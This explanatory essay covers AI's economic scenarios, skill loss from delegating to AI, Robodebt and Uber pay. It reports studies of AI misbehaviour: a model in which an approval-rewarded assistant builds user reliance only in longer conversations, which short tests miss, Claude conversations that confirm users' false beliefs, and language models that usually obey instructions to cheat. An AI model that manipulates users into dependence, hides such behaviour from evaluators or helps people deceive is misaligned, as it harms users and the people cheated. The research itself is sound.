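The AI company Anthropic has tried to work out what larger effects would look like. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of office work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Charles Jones also devised the welfare measure that put France close to the US.

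Coyle's post for the Bennett School of Public Policy gives the growth rates for their three scenarios. The last comparison in the third column is derived from the GDP levels given in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

| Scenario | Growth in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
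|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | +1.6% | Up about 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 5.4% | +8.3% | Within the historical range |
| Extreme | 15.4% | About +32% | About 12% |

The gains and losses fall on different people. In the substantial scenario described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI can do half of all knowledge work, and knowledge workers' wages stall while everyone else's rise. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows fastest and the most people lose their jobs. Unemployment reaches 18% among people who began in office occupations, and their wages end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI.

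Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out recessions and financial crises, so the extreme case omits the kind of spending loss seen in the layoff trap. Including such losses could raise unemployment and slow growth. Coyle counts the scenarios among studies that neglect what people want.

Even so, the extreme scenario allows a rough estimate of the cost of compensating the losers. US GDP would be $44.4 trillion in 2030, about $11 trillion more than without AI. Unemployment of 12% instead of 4% would put roughly 14 million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million. Paying each of them $70,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion, less than a tenth of the extra output. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, draws a similar conclusion in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026): "Policymakers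 should get ready to spend." This estimate excludes people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and the payments would depend on the government being able to tax the extra income, some of which may belong to companies and shareholders abroad.

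## What people lose when they delegate decisions to automated systems

Payments could replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI, but they would not give people back the decisions that AI makes in their place. Delegation means letting an automated system make a decision, or routinely following its advice. A person who delegates can lose the decision itself, the skill to make it, and the power to contest or reverse it. For example, a woman who lets an app invest her pension gives up the decision. If ten years later she can no longer tell a good fund from a bad one, she has also lost the skill. If the pension company then removes the option to choose her own funds, she can't take the decision back.

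People often delegate decisions without losing control. A driver who follows her phone's directions can look at the map, take another road or switch the phone off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. They don't count this as disempowerment, because people can still see their situation accurately and act on their values without that skill.

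The right to withdraw a decision from an AI system is worth less to someone who can't tell when to use it. Checking the system's work takes some of the same skill as doing the work, so a person who loses that skill may no longer be able to tell when the system is wrong.

### How skill and reliance feed each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks and gives a share of them, p, to AI. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill is a. Work at skill θ has an error of (1 − θ)². Two rules describe what happens over time:

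change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first rule, the learner improves by doing tasks herself and forgets by delegating them, and Δ sets how fast she forgets. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's errors are smaller than hers and less when they are larger, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The terms in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

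If a teacher fixes the share of delegated tasks, a learner's skill settles at the same level whether they start out good or bad. With Δ at 2 and a fifth of the tasks delegated, that level is 0.67.

The result changes when the learner chooses what share of her tasks to delegate. Suppose she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. If she delegates 30% of her tasks, practice outweighs forgetting and her skill rises above the AI's. She notices that her own work is better, so she delegates less and improves further, until she has full skill and delegates nothing. If she starts by delegating 40%, her skill falls below the AI's. The AI then looks like the better choice, so she delegates more and forgets more, until she has no skill left and delegates everything. The threshold between these outcomes is an initial share of one third, so two people with the same ability and the same software can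 end up at opposite extremes because one of them used it slightly more at the start.

A better AI lowers the share of tasks a learner can delegate without losing skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even a learner who matches it has to delegate less than about 11% of her tasks to keep her skill, and the limit is no higher for a weaker learner.

Delegating tasks to AI can improve a learner's results at first but leave her worse off later. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who works alone has an error of 0.36. If she gives 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, her average error immediately falls to about 0.33. Without AI, however, she would have practised on every task, overtaken the AI and kept improving. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts below the AI's level would, after some point, have done better without it. An employer who measures only output would see the early gain and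 have no warning of the later loss.

That theorem depends on assumptions that are generous to people, namely that they eventually become perfect with practice and that the AI never becomes perfect. If practice could take a person only to 0.7 and the AI was at 0.9, delegating everything permanently would produce better work. She would still lose her skill, and with it her ability to check the AI, but her employer's figures would correctly show that output had improved.

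### Whether lost skill comes back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, find a similar pair of outcomes for whole populations. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of full skill as long as AI performs below about 80% of human expert level. When AI reaches 90%, average skill ends up at 0.16. The fall is steepest at about 85%, a level they think GPT-4 had already reached in March 2023, judging by four benchmarks. They call this threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test.

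Their equation for skill, H, when people delegate a share D of their tasks is:

change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

β is the speed of forgetting and α the speed of learning. Learning also depends on how much skill people already have, plus a small amount, ε, that lets beginners start from nothing. With ε at 0.01, a population that has forgotten almost everything relearns very slowly at first. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

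They give the recovery time as roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01, but their own equation implies a faster recovery. Once people start to relearn, each bit of skill speeds up the next, so a population that gave up AI completely would get from zero to half of full skill in about 4.6/α. Their simulations support this, since cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 makes recovery take less than three times as long. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, too, anyone who has a little skill left and stops delegating recovers fully.

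In both models, people stay dependent mainly because the AI is better than they are and they see no reason to stop using it. A school or employer can change that by requiring practice. Park and colleagues find that making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles their final skill, though only from 0.16 to 0.31. A profession that had lost its last teachers would be worse off than either model suggests.

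Huang and Vishnoi describe how to test this. Researchers would give people randomly chosen tasks without AI at regular intervals, record how much they delegate the rest of the time, and delay access to AI for some of them. If early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled, that would be evidence against the model. To test irreversibility, researchers would also have to take the AI away and see how quickly skill returned. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest making such tests routine, so that organisations improve the joint performance of people and AI only as long as people's unaided performance doesn't fall.

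Park and colleagues' most ambitious test uses maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model fits the scores closely, but much else changed in schools as the internet spread. Internet use is also taken from the data rather than predicted by the model, so the test doesn't cover the part of the model that produces the threshold, in which people decide how much to delegate.

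Park and colleagues cite more direct evidence from real work, a study of 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel). After AI had helped with some of their examinations for about three months, they found pre-cancerous growths in about 22% of their unaided examinations, down from about 28% before. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

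In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, school pupils who could use GPT-4 freely in four maths sessions later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop. The pupils with free access had failed to learn something rather than forgotten it, but they were still less able to do the work alone.

The evidence on pilots is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues use a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator after years of flying with autopilots. They treat this as a 38% loss of skill, but the pilots may have got slightly worse or much worse, depending on how close each one was to the pass mark beforehand.

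People's unaided performance can get worse within weeks of starting to use AI. Whether that harms anyone depends on how often the AI is unavailable or wrong. A patient is better off with a good AI and a doctor whose own skills have declined slightly than with a more skilled doctor who works without AI and misses more growths. When the software is down, though, the patient is worse off with the doctor whose skills have declined.

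### Advice that people approve of

People can also lose control while their skills stay intact. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice, which a person is always free to ignore. The share of her behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes with each message:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman assumes that developers reward the AI for users' approval, and that users who rely on it more also approve of it more. In his example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now because it is less helpful, but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the later gains total less than 0.1, so the best policy is to answer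 helpfully every time. With one more round, they total more than 0.1, and the best policy is to build reliance first. A developer who tested the AI only in shorter conversations would not see it switch to building reliance.

The example assumes that reliance never fades. If it does fade, people drift back to independence once the AI stops encouraging reliance, which makes this kind of dependence easier to reverse than the loss of a skill. Researchers could check by recording how often the same users take the AI's advice over several months, and again after a break. Oberman shows that an outside limit on the AI's influence would cap how much control the user can lose from then on, and that wiping the AI's memory of her often enough would remove the reward for building reliance. Neither would undo what she has already done on bad advice.

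*Who's in Charge?* provides data on real conversations. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models did the rating, so that no researcher read the conversations. They looked for three risks:

- The AI could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
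- The user hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to an ex-husband.

The first risk was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two were rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At least one of the risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic.

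These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to tell a chatbot they regret its advice. Even 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day for a service that handles 100 million.

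Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when users had come to believe something false.

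Approval is a poor target when people hand over the most judgement, for much the same reason as clicks are on social media. Asking for ratings a month later would catch some of the messages people regret, but it would do little about false beliefs, because people who hold them don't know anything went wrong. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, though, and someone who asks for a break-up message may simply be pleased to get one.

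The effect on training also seems weaker than the ratings suggest. Anthropic scores possible answers with a preference model, which predicts which answer people would favour. Anthropic also trains this model to favour honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make the AI much more or less likely to take over in 360 invented conversations designed to prompt that behaviour.

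### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also behave worse when they delegate a task than when they do it themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a simple program how to report for them.

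| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote the exact rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes rules has to tell the program to report a 2 as a 6, while someone using the dial only has to ask for profit, as a manager does when she gives an AI agent a sales target. The dial exaggerates the difference because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

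In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people to in the die game, and only slightly more often in a game about declaring income for tax. But people told to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, whereas four language models from 2023 and 2024 complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Ending the instructions with an explicit ban on the particular lie reduced cheating most, but whoever writes the ban has to anticipate the lie.

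Employees can limit what a dishonest boss does by refusing to take part, and a firm that delegates to software may lose that limit without anyone deciding to remove it. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish, though. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people less selfish in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. After trying a task both with and without delegation, 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do it themselves next time. Employees may not get that choice if their firm's competitors have automated.

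### Robodebt

The people in these studies mostly chose to delegate. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, a government delegated decisions about other people, who had no say. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central step was dividing one number by another.

The 2015 federal budget included about A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from stricter checks on welfare payments, and this scheme was a large part of those checks. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commission that later investigated the scheme said it was struck by how far officials would go to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings".

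People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then went back to university and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$3,900, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the commission, points out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

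Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for pay records before raising a debt. By late 2016 the automated system was sending roughly that many letters a week, and people who received one had to prove the figure wrong. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Some people therefore needed six-year-old payslips.

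The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business) and collected more than A$750 million of that (The New Daily, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Many people who appealed won. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions against averaging did not stop the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions and the government didn't appeal against them, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Later that month the Federal Court ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government agreed to a settlement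 worth A$1.2 billion in 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

The scheme's savings were largely imaginary because its figures counted debts the government had claimed, whether or not anyone owed them. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* discusses the "unreality" of the projections alongside the cost of refunds and inquiries. A modern AI system would probably estimate fortnightly incomes better than dividing annual income by 26, but it would not help the people it still got wrong if they had to disprove a debt with payslips they no longer had.

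Robodebt is also evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, because a Federal Court challenge eventually ended it. That took more than four years, even though the error could be explained in a sentence.

### Pay that drivers can't predict

Uber used to pay British drivers by distance and time and keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. From early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the years before and after this change, using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers.

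After inflation, Uber drivers' average hourly pay before costs such as fuel fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures include the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a job, which a British employment tribunal has said should be counted. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. By that measure, pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the 14% drop came from longer waits, which Uber doesn't pay for. A company that tracked only its own measure would miss most of the fall in its drivers' pay.

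Among 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company says. But its share of the median trip rose to 29%, and it took a larger share of expensive fares.

Experienced drivers also lost the use of their skill at judging which trips are worth taking at which times. To test how useful this skill still was, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting 2023 pay. A model trained on 2023 trips worked well again for 2024, so drivers may be able to relearn the pattern, at least until Uber changes it.

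These figures don't prove that the algorithm caused the fall in pay. Drivers complained of many new competitors in the same period, which would also lengthen waits. The 258 drivers volunteered their records through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

Drivers had little chance to check any of this themselves. Uber stopped showing them what passengers paid and banned them from asking. Binns and colleagues could work out Uber's share of each fare only because data protection law entitles drivers to copies of their own records.
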